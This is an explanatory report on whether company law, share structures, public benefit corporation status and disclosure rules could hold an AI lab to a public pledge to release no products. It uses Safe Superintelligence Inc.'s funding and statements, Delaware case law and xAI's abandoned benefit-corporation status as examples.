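# Legal and governance tools that could bind an AI lab to a pledge to release no products

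## What a pledge to forgo products is, and what would make it binding

A product-free pledge is a public promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) lab not to sell or release anything until it reaches a stated research goal. The goal is typically a safe form of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at most kinds of thinking. The best-known pledge comes from Safe Superintelligence Inc., which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two colleagues in 2024. Its launch statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, describes a lab with "one goal and one product".

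A lab that sells nothing still has to pay for computers and researchers, so it takes money from investors, who expect a return. Safe Superintelligence has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026). Taking the money does not in itself oblige a lab to keep to its plan, and the founder can announce a new one at any time. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever in November 2025 whether Safe Superintelligence still meant to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever began his answer with "Maybe".

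Apart from the founders' resolve, company law is the main thing that could hold an AI lab to a pledge to release no products. A mission lock is any legal arrangement that makes it hard for later managers and investors to abandon a company's stated purpose or promise. Without one, the pledge is only a statement of what the founders currently intend.

### Why a lab would make the promise, and why it might regret it

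The main attraction of such a pledge is freedom from commercial racing. A company that sells AI models has to keep up with its rivals' launches, which Sutskever described to Patel as a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs. A lab with no products can stay out of the market until it is ready. Sutskever also argued that companies with products use much of their computing power to run finished models for customers and assign engineers, sales staff and researchers to product features, so research gets a smaller share of their budgets than it appears from the headline sums. Patel answered with public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion in total at that point.

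A lab that releases no products gives up the revenue they would bring in. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, noted that the lab's launch statement did not make clear how the founders would pay their bills and reward their investors. Seventeen months later, Sutskever told Patel that the lab was concentrating on research and that the answer would become clear. He also acknowledged that the plan might change if superintelligence turned out to be far off.

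A lab with no products also loses public testing. Patel pointed out that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he saw no reason why advanced AI should be different. Sutskever accepted much of this. He said people cannot grasp a powerful AI by reading an essay about it. Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, which might change his company's plans.

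A lab could drop its pledge because its investors had lost patience, or because it had honestly concluded that early release was safer. An outsider would have trouble telling which, and a mechanism that stops a lab from giving in to investors will generally also stop it from acting on an honest safety judgment.

### Why saying it in public is not enough

A contract normally needs two parties who each give something in exchange. Someone who reads a company's pledge in an interview or on a web page has given the company nothing, so they have no contract to enforce.

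Company law does not fill the gap for a member of the public who feels let down by a lab's change of strategy. Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law* explains that company law governs relations among the shareholders, the managers and the corporation itself, while other bodies of law, such as employment and environmental law, cover a company's conduct towards everybody else.

There are narrow exceptions. An investor who bought shares because of a statement the founder knew to be false may have a fraud claim, and an employee who gave up another job because of a definite promise may argue that the company is liable for breaking it. Neither claim would help much in enforcing a pledge to release no products. A founder who meant the pledge in 2024 and changed course in 2027 did not lie in 2024, and a phrase like "our sole focus" is unlikely to count as a definite promise.

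Elon Musk sued OpenAI over a much weightier commitment than a line on a website. He had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it money. He claimed that its later turn towards profit broke a founding contract and a charitable trust, which is an obligation to use assets for a charitable purpose. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, rejected his claims because he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission, which the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) treats as the core question of the case.

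The verdict is therefore weak evidence on whether founding promises are binding. It is better evidence of the risk of waiting to sue. A company can move away from a promise in small steps over many years, and by the time the breach is beyond doubt, it may be too late to bring a claim.

### How a company makes and changes its decisions

Most American startups incorporate in Delaware, wherever they operate, so Delaware's rules matter most here. Founders create a company by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state. This document sets out what the company may do, what kinds of shares it has and what rights each kind carries. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's introduction to its company law, a typical certificate permits any lawful business. A founder could write a narrower purpose, since the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* ties a company's powers to the purposes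 in its certificate.

The board of directors runs the company, setting long-term strategy and hiring and dismissing the chief executive. Shareholders own the shares but do not manage the business (Open Casebook). The board therefore decides whether to launch a product, unless it has left that decision to executives.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which the law places on people who manage the affairs of others. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests of the company and its shareholders above their own, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. *The Delaware Way* describes these duties as owed to the corporation and its shareholders. That description does not include the public or the people whom an unsafe AI system might harm.

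Courts apply the duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that the directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, provided that most of them had no conflicting interest in it. If the board of a research-only lab votes to launch a chatbot, the rule protects that vote as an ordinary choice of strategy. A board that turns down the chatbot and waits can claim the same protection, although the duty of loyalty obliges it to consider which lawful and ethical course would serve the shareholders best. In both cases the decision belongs to the directors, and the founder's old interview has no legal weight.

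Shareholders have influence mainly through votes. They elect directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director with or without a reason. Some large transactions need shareholders' consent, as do changes to the certificate of incorporation. Under the usual Delaware procedure for changing the certificate, the board passes a resolution and a majority of the shares must then approve it, unless the certificate requires a supermajority, such as 75%.

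A company can create several classes of shares and give one of them rights that the others lack, which is important for mission locks. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the certificate of incorporation may let the holders of one class elect one or more directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. The certificate may also give some directors more votes than others. A class with rights of this kind is called a special share class, and it often carries little or no claim on profits.

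Investors in startups also bargain for rights by contract. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms typically receive seats on the board and preferred shares, which usually put them ahead of ordinary shareholders when the company pays out money. Investor agreements set out the details, and many follow templates from the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body. Investors tend to gain more control as they put in more money. Insight Partners invested $29 million in nCino, a maker of banking software, in 2015 and gained the right to appoint one director. By 2018 it held more than half of the shares.

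These agreements are private contracts among the people who sign them. An investor could insist on a clause that forbids products and later sue to enforce it. But the investor could also agree to delete the clause, and no outsider would have a say.

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim. A shareholder can have standing to sue directors for a breach of fiduciary duty, and a party to a contract can sue on the contract. A worried citizen or a rival lab normally cannot bring either claim, even if the lab has clearly broken its pledge.

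### Five questions to put to a pledge

The founder of Larkfield AI, an invented lab, writes on her blog, "Larkfield will release no products until we have built safe superintelligence." Whether this pledge binds Larkfield depends on five things.

1. Rule: what exactly do the words forbid, and until when? The post does not define "product". It might or might not cover a paid research contract, or a private licence to an investor. The end point is just as loose. Sutskever told Patel that he pictures superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old, eager and quick but short of knowledge, who learns each job after release. On that view a lab could declare the goal reached quite early, and much of what others would call product testing would come afterwards. Nobody could show from the text of the post that Larkfield had broken it.

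2. Enforcer: who has both the power and the standing to act on a breach? The readers of the blog have no contract. Larkfield's shareholders can sue the directors for disloyalty or carelessness, but a new business strategy is neither.

3. Amendment: who can change the rule, and by what vote? The founder can edit the post in five minutes. The board need not even do that, since the post was never a decision of the company's board and the directors can simply approve a launch.

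4. Information: how would the enforcer find out? A public launch is hard to miss, but a confidential sale to one customer is easy to hide, and a private company has no general duty to show outsiders its contracts or the minutes of its board. The choice to build a product also comes long before the launch, when stopping it would cost least. Larkfield's readers have no right to hear about any of this.

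5. Remedy: what follows a breach? A court can order a company to stop or to pay damages, and a well-drafted agreement can transfer board seats. Nothing of the kind follows from the post. Some staff may resign, journalists may quote the old promise, and Larkfield keeps the revenue.

The post fails on every question. Real arrangements usually do well on some and badly on others, and one bad answer can undo several good ones. A precise prohibition is worth little if the directors it restrains can repeal it on their own, and a trustee with wide powers cannot use them on a deal that nobody tells her about.

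### Locking the decision and locking the decider

Larkfield's founder could try to repair her pledge in two quite different ways.

The founder could write the prohibition itself into the certificate of incorporation, barring the company from releasing products before it reaches a defined goal. Delaware law leaves room for this because the board manages the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the certificate. Anyone with the text could then compare it with what the company does. But the founder would have to define "product" and "safe superintelligence" years before anyone knows what the technology will look like, and a poor definition would either allow what she meant to stop or forbid something harmless.

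Or she could fix who decides whether to release products. The certificate would not mention products, but a special share class, perhaps held by a charity or an independent trust, would elect most of the board. These directors could respond to events that no drafter foresaw, but they could also approve a product next month without breaking a rule. The protection this gives depends on who the directors are, what management tells them and whether they will stand up to investors and staff.

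A pledge that works by binding the decision-makers must also bind enough directors to control the board's vote. Fan and Nguyen recount the sale of FairX, a startup that was building a futures exchange. Its investor Hyde Park Venture Partners owned about 15% of the company and had appointed one of its three directors. When the crypto exchange Coinbase offered to buy FairX, Hyde Park's director opposed the deal, but the two founders on the board outvoted him.

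Both kinds of lock are vulnerable when a company runs short of cash. Another of Fan and Nguyen's cases concerns a cloud-security startup in which New Enterprise Associates, a large venture firm, had invested $36.1 million in return for preferred shares and one of five board seats. The business struggled, and the board approved a rescue financing that raised only $8 million. The deal converted the existing preferred shares into ordinary ones and cut New Enterprise Associates' stake from 32% to 14%. The new investors received 60% of the votes and control of the board, and the new board then voted unanimously to amend the certificate of incorporation. Nobody in that case was trying to protect a mission, and a carefully built special share class might have held out better. But a lab that sells nothing depends on investors' money, so it has to reopen its terms with them each time cash runs low.

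## Safe Superintelligence Inc.: the pledge and the public record

Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) on 19 June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Fortune, 2024). The three founders made an unusually plain pledge to release no products, but they have published almost nothing about what, if anything, binds the company to it.

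### The pledge in the company's words

On its website, SSI called itself a "straight-shot" lab, meaning it would go directly to superintelligence without selling weaker systems on the way. It said it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders added that their business model insulated safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. They did not mention the company's legal form, board or shares.

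Sutskever went further in a Bloomberg interview that month, saying that the company's first product would be the safe superintelligence and that "it will not do anything else up until then", as quoted by GZERO Media.

The website and Bloomberg versions of SSI's pledge differ in what they forbid. The website version commits SSI to "one product", which arguably still allows it to publish a paper or give away a research model, since neither is obviously a product. The Bloomberg version rules out both because it commits SSI to doing nothing else.

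The end point was also vague from the start. Sutskever told Bloomberg that by "safe" he meant something like nuclear safety, not the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety. The comparison conveys how serious he was, but it doesn't provide a test that a model could pass or fail. In September 2024 he told reporters that choosing such tests would take significant research and that he had no definitive answers yet, according to Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024).

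### How Sutskever has qualified it

Sutskever first hedged the pledge in that same interview, less than three months after the launch. He repeated that the first product would be the safe superintelligence. A strict reading of the June pledge would therefore rule out releasing an AI as smart as humans first. But when Reuters asked whether SSI would do so, he said the world would have changed so much by then that he could not easily offer a definitive plan, and that the decision might not be the company's alone.

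By November 2025, Ilya Sutskever had specific doubts. He gave Dwarkesh Patel two reasons "to not be quite straight shot": superintelligence might take a long time, and the public would benefit from seeing powerful AI at work. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. Venture capital funds commonly have to return money to their backers within about ten years. If the wait were close to 20 years, many of the funds that invest in companies like his would reach that deadline before such a system existed.

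He also changed what a straight shot would involve. He told Patel that even on that plan SSI would release its system gradually, and that the open question was what it would release first. Combined with his loose definition of superintelligence, gradual release would let SSI improve its promised product while customers used it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with models they make smaller claims about.

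Sutskever has said in public that he may not keep the pledge he made, but SSI has not withdrawn it. He argued both sides and announced no new plan. Eight months later, in July 2026, SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) repeated the company's original wording, describing a lab with one goal and one product. Sequoia Capital, one of the investors, uses the same line on its page about the company.

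### Money and the pressure that comes with it

SSI's first investors knew they were backing a person more than a plan. In June 2024 The Information joked that any investor had to be comfortable with "the total absence of any business plan". SSI still raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, an October 2026 article on research-heavy AI startups.

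In early 2025 Greenoaks Capital led a round of about $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, six times SSI's $5 billion valuation of the previous September. The Wall Street Journal reported those terms from unnamed people familiar with them, and JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* repeated the Journal's account. SSI had about 20 employees at the time. The Insider, drawing on The Information, dates the later valuation of $32 billion to April 2025.

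Meta tried to buy SSI while SSI was raising money at that valuation. Sutskever told Patel that he had said no and that his co-founder Gross "in some sense said yes". Gross, who was then SSI's chief executive, left in mid-2025 for Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. Sutskever said that Gross was able to cash out much of his stake and that nobody else from SSI joined Meta. Sutskever became chief executive, and he and Levy now lead the company.

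Meta's offer to buy SSI is the closest the pledge has come to being tested. A takeover would have threatened the pledge as much as a product launch, because Meta could then have changed SSI's plans. Sutskever's "I said no" suggests that the decision was his, but it does not explain why he was able to make it. He may hold enough votes to block a sale, the board may have agreed with him, or he may have turned Meta down before the directors had a formal offer to consider. Only the votes would give him a power he could use again against a hostile board, and they would protect the pledge only for as long as he wanted to keep it.

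On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a partnership and what they called a substantial investment, without disclosing the amount or terms. Citing a single source, Seetharaman (2026) reported in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* that the investment was $5 billion in equity. The deal gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform, and the companies expect it to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold.

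Before this, SSI had developed its systems on chips from Google, whose parent Alphabet is also a shareholder (Exame, 2026). Two of SSI's investors therefore also sell it computing power. Globes expected SSI to repay Nvidia's investment by buying Nvidia's processors. An investor that earns money from the lab's purchases has some reason to be patient about the lab's own sales. A venture fund is likely to lose patience sooner, because it gets nothing back until it can sell its shares or the company pays out money.

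Published totals for SSI's funding differ:

| Total raised | Whose figure | When |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Sutskever, speaking to Patel | November 2025, before Nvidia invested |
| More than $7 billion | PitchBook, a financial data company, as cited by SiliconANGLE | July 2026 |
| $7 billion | Globes, which named no source | August 2026 |
| $8 billion | The Economist, as cited by Singh | October 2026 |

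The Economist's total matches Sutskever's $3 billion plus the $5 billion that Seetharaman reported from Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) did not specify which rounds the PitchBook figure includes, and Globes gave no breakdown either. SSI has billions of dollars by any of these counts, and it has made no sales.

There is less evidence that investors are pushing for a product. In August 2026 Globes cited unattributed estimates that some of them were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. It listed several of the company's backers but did not identify which were pressing him. Such pressure is plausible given the sums involved, but neither SSI nor any investor has confirmed it.

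### The model that investors expected in August 2026

The most specific prediction of a release came from an investor. In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to release its first model that month, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Atreides owns part of SSI, so Baker may well have known the company's plans, but he was not speaking for it. On 26 August Globes presented his claim as a prediction of a launch by early the following week, and noted that Sutskever was silent.

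The rest was rumour, none of which SSI confirmed. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, posted that he had access to a new model that would be the year's most important release, but did not name the lab. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, passed on what he called unverified talk of a breakthrough in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its initial training. A University of Toronto researcher praised an unnamed, low-profile company's model, which seemed to know everything he had written in 15 years. Globes also cited experts who believed that people close to Sutskever were already testing SSI's model in secret.

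Later coverage mentions no public launch by SSI in August. Singh's article of 22 October describes the company's funding and goals but reports no release. It names Tinker, a product from another new lab, Thinking Machines Lab, and cites The Economist's count that fewer than 35% of 29 such labs had released anything commercial. A first model from SSI would have belonged in that article. The public record to late October 2026 therefore shows no public model or product from SSI, although a private trial could have gone unreported.

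Some forecasters had doubted the August date. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, summed up SSI's output as "No model, no product, no paper". It treated Baker's remark as significant news but put the chance that SSI would release or announce anything publicly in 2026 at 8%. It also gave a 42% chance that the company would have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

The rumoured model may well not have broken the pledge. Globes described a system that updates its own weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, as it reads new documents. This resembles the quick learner that Sutskever had described to Patel as superintelligence. SSI could have called it the first version of the one product it had promised, and outsiders could not have refuted the claim because there was no agreed test. A free private trial would be even harder to judge, because SSI would have sold nothing but would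 have gone beyond internal research.

### What the company has disclosed about its structure

A legal lock on the pledge would appear in SSI's structure, and the company has said little about it.

| Matter | What is known | What SSI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | It is an American corporation, as "Inc." indicates | The state of incorporation, and whether it is a public benefit corporation |
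| Board | Sutskever is chief executive, and he and Levy lead the company | How many directors there are, who they are and who elects them |
| Share classes | Investors, including Nvidia, have bought equity | What classes exist and what rights each carries |
| Founder votes | Sutskever says that he refused Meta's offer | Whether he can outvote the other shareholders or the board |
| Investor rights | Nvidia gained access to SSI's research before it invested | Board seats, vetoes, rights to information, and any right to demand or forbid a product |

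A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Neither the launch statement nor the Nvidia announcement describes SSI as one. SSI's name doesn't settle the question, because Delaware lets public benefit corporations leave the label out of their names, though some include it, such as OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. SSI's status therefore can't be determined without its certificate of incorporation.

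If SSI is a Delaware corporation, as most American startups are, anyone, shareholder or not, can buy a copy of its certificate of incorporation from the state's Division of Corporations for a modest fee. Outsiders obtained Anthropic's certificate this way. SSI's certificate would show whether the company is a public benefit corporation and whether its stated purpose mentions superintelligence. It would also show the classes of shares, the votes attached to each, any right of one class to elect directors, and any supermajority needed to change these terms.

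A company normally has to amend its certificate of incorporation when it creates a new series of preferred shares, so the filings from SSI's successive funding rounds could show whether power moved from the founders to the investors as the amounts raised grew. Delaware corporations also list their directors in the annual franchise tax report they file with the state.

These documents leave out much of what determines who controls a company. The certificate states how many shares the company may issue, but not who owns them. It may give the preferred shareholders one board seat, while a separate voting agreement commits all the shareholders to fill that seat with a particular firm's nominee. The voting agreement, the investors' rights agreements, any side letters and the bylaws (the company's internal rules on matters such as meetings and officers) stay private. If a trust held some of the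 shares, the certificate might describe the powers of those shares without revealing who the trustees were or what instructions they had. Those details would be in the trust agreement, which the company would not have to file with the state.

The certificate can confirm a binding restriction on product releases if one is written there, but it can't rule out a restriction elsewhere. For example, Sequoia Capital might have a contractual right to veto product launches or to push for one, and the certificate could look the same either way.

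Shareholders can learn more about SSI than the public can. Delaware law lets them inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, and large investors usually bargain for regular reports. Nvidia invested after getting what the two companies called "rare access" to closely guarded research. Outsiders get very little information. According to JNS, in 2025 SSI discouraged its staff from mentioning the company on their LinkedIn profiles and made interview candidates leave their phones in a cage that blocks radio signals.

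### Why disclosure laws may miss a lab with no revenue

New state laws on advanced AI offer only a limited way round this secrecy, because their heaviest duties depend on a developer's revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois's SB 315 reserves its heaviest duties for developers above the same revenue figure.

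California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including the internal governance that makes sure staff follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This second duty would suit SSI particularly well, since the main risks from a lab that releases no models come from internal use. But the duty depends on revenue, and a lab that sells nothing has no sales revenue, so it can develop a very powerful system without having to send the state those summaries.

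SSI's investors do not change the result. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Nvidia's enormous revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled SSI, and neither company has suggested that it does.

If SSI has crossed the computing threshold, some lighter duties apply to it. It would have to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. It would also have to publish a short report on any new frontier model it deploys. But the statute does not count giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate a model as deployment, so the rumoured private tests might not have triggered that report. The civil penalties for failing to publish or report, up to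 $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. SSI has not published how much computing power it uses for training, so outsiders cannot tell whether even the lighter duties apply.

The revenue test also takes effect with a delay. If SSI released a paid model in March 2027 and earned $600 million from it by December, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, nine months after it had abandoned or fulfilled its pledge.

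Lawmakers sensibly set the revenue threshold to spare small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of size for a lab funded by investors. A test based on capital raised or computing costs would include a company like SSI. Even then, the lab would have to disclose how it handles catastrophic risk and perhaps who makes its safety decisions, but not whether anything binds it to a promise about products.

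### The five questions for SSI

1. Rule: SSI's public wording allows "one product", and Sutskever's Bloomberg interview ruled out everything else. SSI has not defined "product" or published a test for a safe superintelligence. Whether any version appears in the certificate of incorporation or in a contract is not public.

2. Enforcer: not public. No known person or body has a specific right to enforce the pledge.

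3. Amendment: the company can rewrite its website whenever it likes. Who could change a formal restriction, and by what vote, is not public.

4. Information: the public would learn of an open launch and probably not of a private one. Nvidia has seen some of the research. What SSI must tell its investors, and whether it would have to warn anyone before it started work on a product, is not public.

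5. Remedy: not public. If SSI launched a chatbot next month, its investors could refuse to put in more money, but they could do that without a pledge.

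## Purpose clauses and public benefit corporations: Delaware law and xAI

If SSI turned out to be a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors would have to weigh the public good alongside shareholders' financial interests, but they would not have to keep its products off the market. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware PBCs, and both sell AI models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a similar form under Nevada law in 2023 and gave it up about a year later. The public did not find out for more than another year.

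A ban on products in the certificate of incorporation would be stricter, but founders seldom write one.

### What Delaware requires of a PBC

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The rules are in eight short sections of the Delaware Code, 361 to 368, under the heading *Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC must follow the ordinary rules for Delaware companies, except where these sections set additional or different ones.

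A founder who wants PBC status must name at least one specific public benefit in the certificate of incorporation. Section 362 defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Almost any decent aim would qualify. Anthropic's is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", as quoted in CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. The founder must also identify the company as a PBC in the certificate's heading. A private company that leaves the label out of its name must tell anyone to whom it issues shares that it is a PBC, so if SSI is one, its investors should already know.

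Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. It does not rank or weight the three.

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented lab whose founder promised on her blog to release no products, becomes a PBC to "develop safe superintelligence for humanity". Its chief executive proposes a chatbot that would bring in $500 million a year. The directors could satisfy their balancing duty either by approving it, because the revenue would pay for safety research, or by rejecting it, because a launch would pull the lab into a commercial race.

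Under the safe harbour in Section 365, a director fulfils her duties to the company and its shareholders if her decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not make her an interested party unless it would in an ordinary company. She owes no duty to the people the company promises to benefit, so Anthropic can name humanity as its beneficiary without giving any outsider a claim.

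Directors who fail to balance the three interests are unlikely to owe damages. Delaware lets a company's certificate excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance the interests counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the certificate provides otherwise. A founder could write stiffer consequences into the certificate, but might then struggle to recruit directors.

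At least every two years, the board must send shareholders a statement on how the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. Because the board chooses the objectives and standards, Larkfield could report on the papers it had published and the safety researchers it had hired without mentioning its abandoned promise.

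The law does not require an independent audit, as CNA points out, and the statement need not go to the public. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) contrasts this with many other states, which require public annual reports and outside evaluations. A Delaware company's certificate or bylaws can require annual statements, publication or outside certification. For a lab that has pledged to release no products, the most useful addition would be a yearly public list of every outsider who had used its models.

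### Who can sue, worked through with numbers

Under section 367 as it stood in August 2026, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

| Value of the company | Holding needed if it is private | Holding needed if it is listed |
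|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $32 billion | $640 million | $2 million |

The last row uses SSI's April 2025 valuation and assumes that all shares have the same value. In practice, employees' ordinary shares are usually worth less than investors' preferred shares. The 2% test is based on the number of shares, not their value, so the cheapest 2% might cost well under $640 million. But outsiders cannot easily buy shares in a private company at any price. An employee with $1 million of shares would need 639 colleagues with the same holding, and SSI had about 20 staff in early 2025. Probably only the founders and the largest investors could qualify, and they are also the most likely to have agreed to a launch.

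Listing the same company on a stock exchange would cut the stake needed to sue under section 367 to one sixteen-thousandth of its shares. Small investors could then sue, but they might well do so to seek more profit. The board must weigh shareholders' financial interests as part of its balancing duty, so a shareholder could use section 367 against a board that refused to sell anything.

A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must also meet the usual conditions. Section 327 generally requires her to have owned shares when the board made the decision she is challenging. A campaigner who bought shares only after Larkfield launched its chatbot therefore could not bring this kind of suit over the launch.

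### The first court ruling on the balancing duty

A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco. The case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

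MPower was short of cash in January 2025. Two of its lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its common stock. One day before MPower had to show a minimum cash balance, they offered it $20 million for the right to convert their debt into shares. National Law Review's *Delaware Court Confirms* reports a conversion price of about $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 at the last valuation in 2021. Full conversion would give the lenders almost 85% of the company. They also gained the right to appoint most of the board and to veto various corporate actions, according to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026). A committee of three directors with no stake in the deal hired its own advisers, looked for alternatives and approved the offer without a shareholder vote.

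Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better price. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty because the rule would contradict their duty to balance three interests. He left open whether courts should examine the sale of a PBC more strictly than an ordinary business decision.

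Cook dismissed the case under the safe harbour. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members had no conflict of interest. To show that the members were uninformed, the plaintiffs had to allege facts about all three interests, as Sidley explains, but their complaint dealt only with price. To show that no sensible person would have approved the deal, they would have had to prove that MPower received essentially nothing in exchange, but it received cash it badly needed. The claim against the two lenders for assisting a breach also failed, because the plaintiffs had not established any breach.

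The ruling gives only indirect guidance on a broken pledge. The plaintiffs wanted more money, and they argued only late in the case, and without supporting facts, that the committee had done no balancing. A shareholder who accused a lab of betraying its purpose would face the same safe harbour. If Larkfield's directors had no conflicts and read a careful memo on each of the three interests before approving the chatbot, the shareholder would probably lose. A higher court could read the statute differently, but the wording leaves little room for another reading.

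### What the form is good for

The best argument for PBC status is that it lets directors turn down money for the public's sake and say so openly. Directors of an ordinary company can often refuse a profitable product too, but they must be able to present the refusal as good for shareholders in the long run.

The difference matters most when a board decides to sell the company. Suppose one buyer offers $40 billion for Larkfield and would launch Larkfield's models at once, while another offers $30 billion and would keep it a research lab. An ordinary board selling control would have to pursue the best value for shareholders. After *Drakes Landing*, a PBC board could take the lower offer if it had properly considered all three interests.

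A company can also use its certificate of incorporation to require directors to give its mission more weight than other interests. OpenAI Group PBC's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, according to CNA.

Critics reply that the form permits restraint but rarely requires it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have very different legal structures, and concludes that all three end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interests. A comparison of three companies cannot show how Anthropic would have behaved as an ordinary corporation. All three also need enormous amounts of capital, which could outweigh any effect of their legal form.

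Still, the statute makes her conclusion plausible. The directors decide how to balance the interests and then assess their own success, and at a private company only large shareholders can sue them. PBC status would help a board that already wanted to keep a product-free pledge, but it would do very little to stop the board from dropping one.

### How a company drops the status

A company stops being a PBC by amending its certificate of incorporation, which Delaware used to make harder than an ordinary amendment. Before 2020, becoming a PBC or ceasing to be one required approval from two-thirds of the outstanding voting shares, under the Delaware Code section *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). The 2020 amendments cut both requirements to a majority of the outstanding shares, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments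 to Delaware’s General Corporation Law* (2020).

The change made it easier for listed companies to become PBCs, and more Delaware companies have since done so (Grunin Center, *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, 2025). It also made it harder to keep a company a PBC. A founder with 35% of the votes could block a company from giving up PBC status under the old rule, but she now needs half. The current PBC provisions require no special vote for leaving, so a founder who wants the old protection has to write a supermajority requirement into the certificate of incorporation.

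### xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation

xAI gave up its status under Nevada's law, which is in several ways stricter than Delaware's. Musk's company incorporated there as an ordinary business in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the next month, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The new form attracted some press attention. Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, presented it as following the example of OpenAI and Anthropic.

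xAI's stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". This is almost word for word how Nevada law defines the general public benefit that every benefit corporation must pursue. It did not mention AI, let alone safety or products.

In May 2024 xAI amended its founding document again and ended its status as a benefit corporation. It still described itself as a Nevada benefit corporation when it sued OpenAI that November, and again in May 2025. Anyone could have requested the amendment from the state, but the change went unreported for fifteen months, until LASST, a legal nonprofit, published an account of it in August 2025. CNBC covered it the same day.

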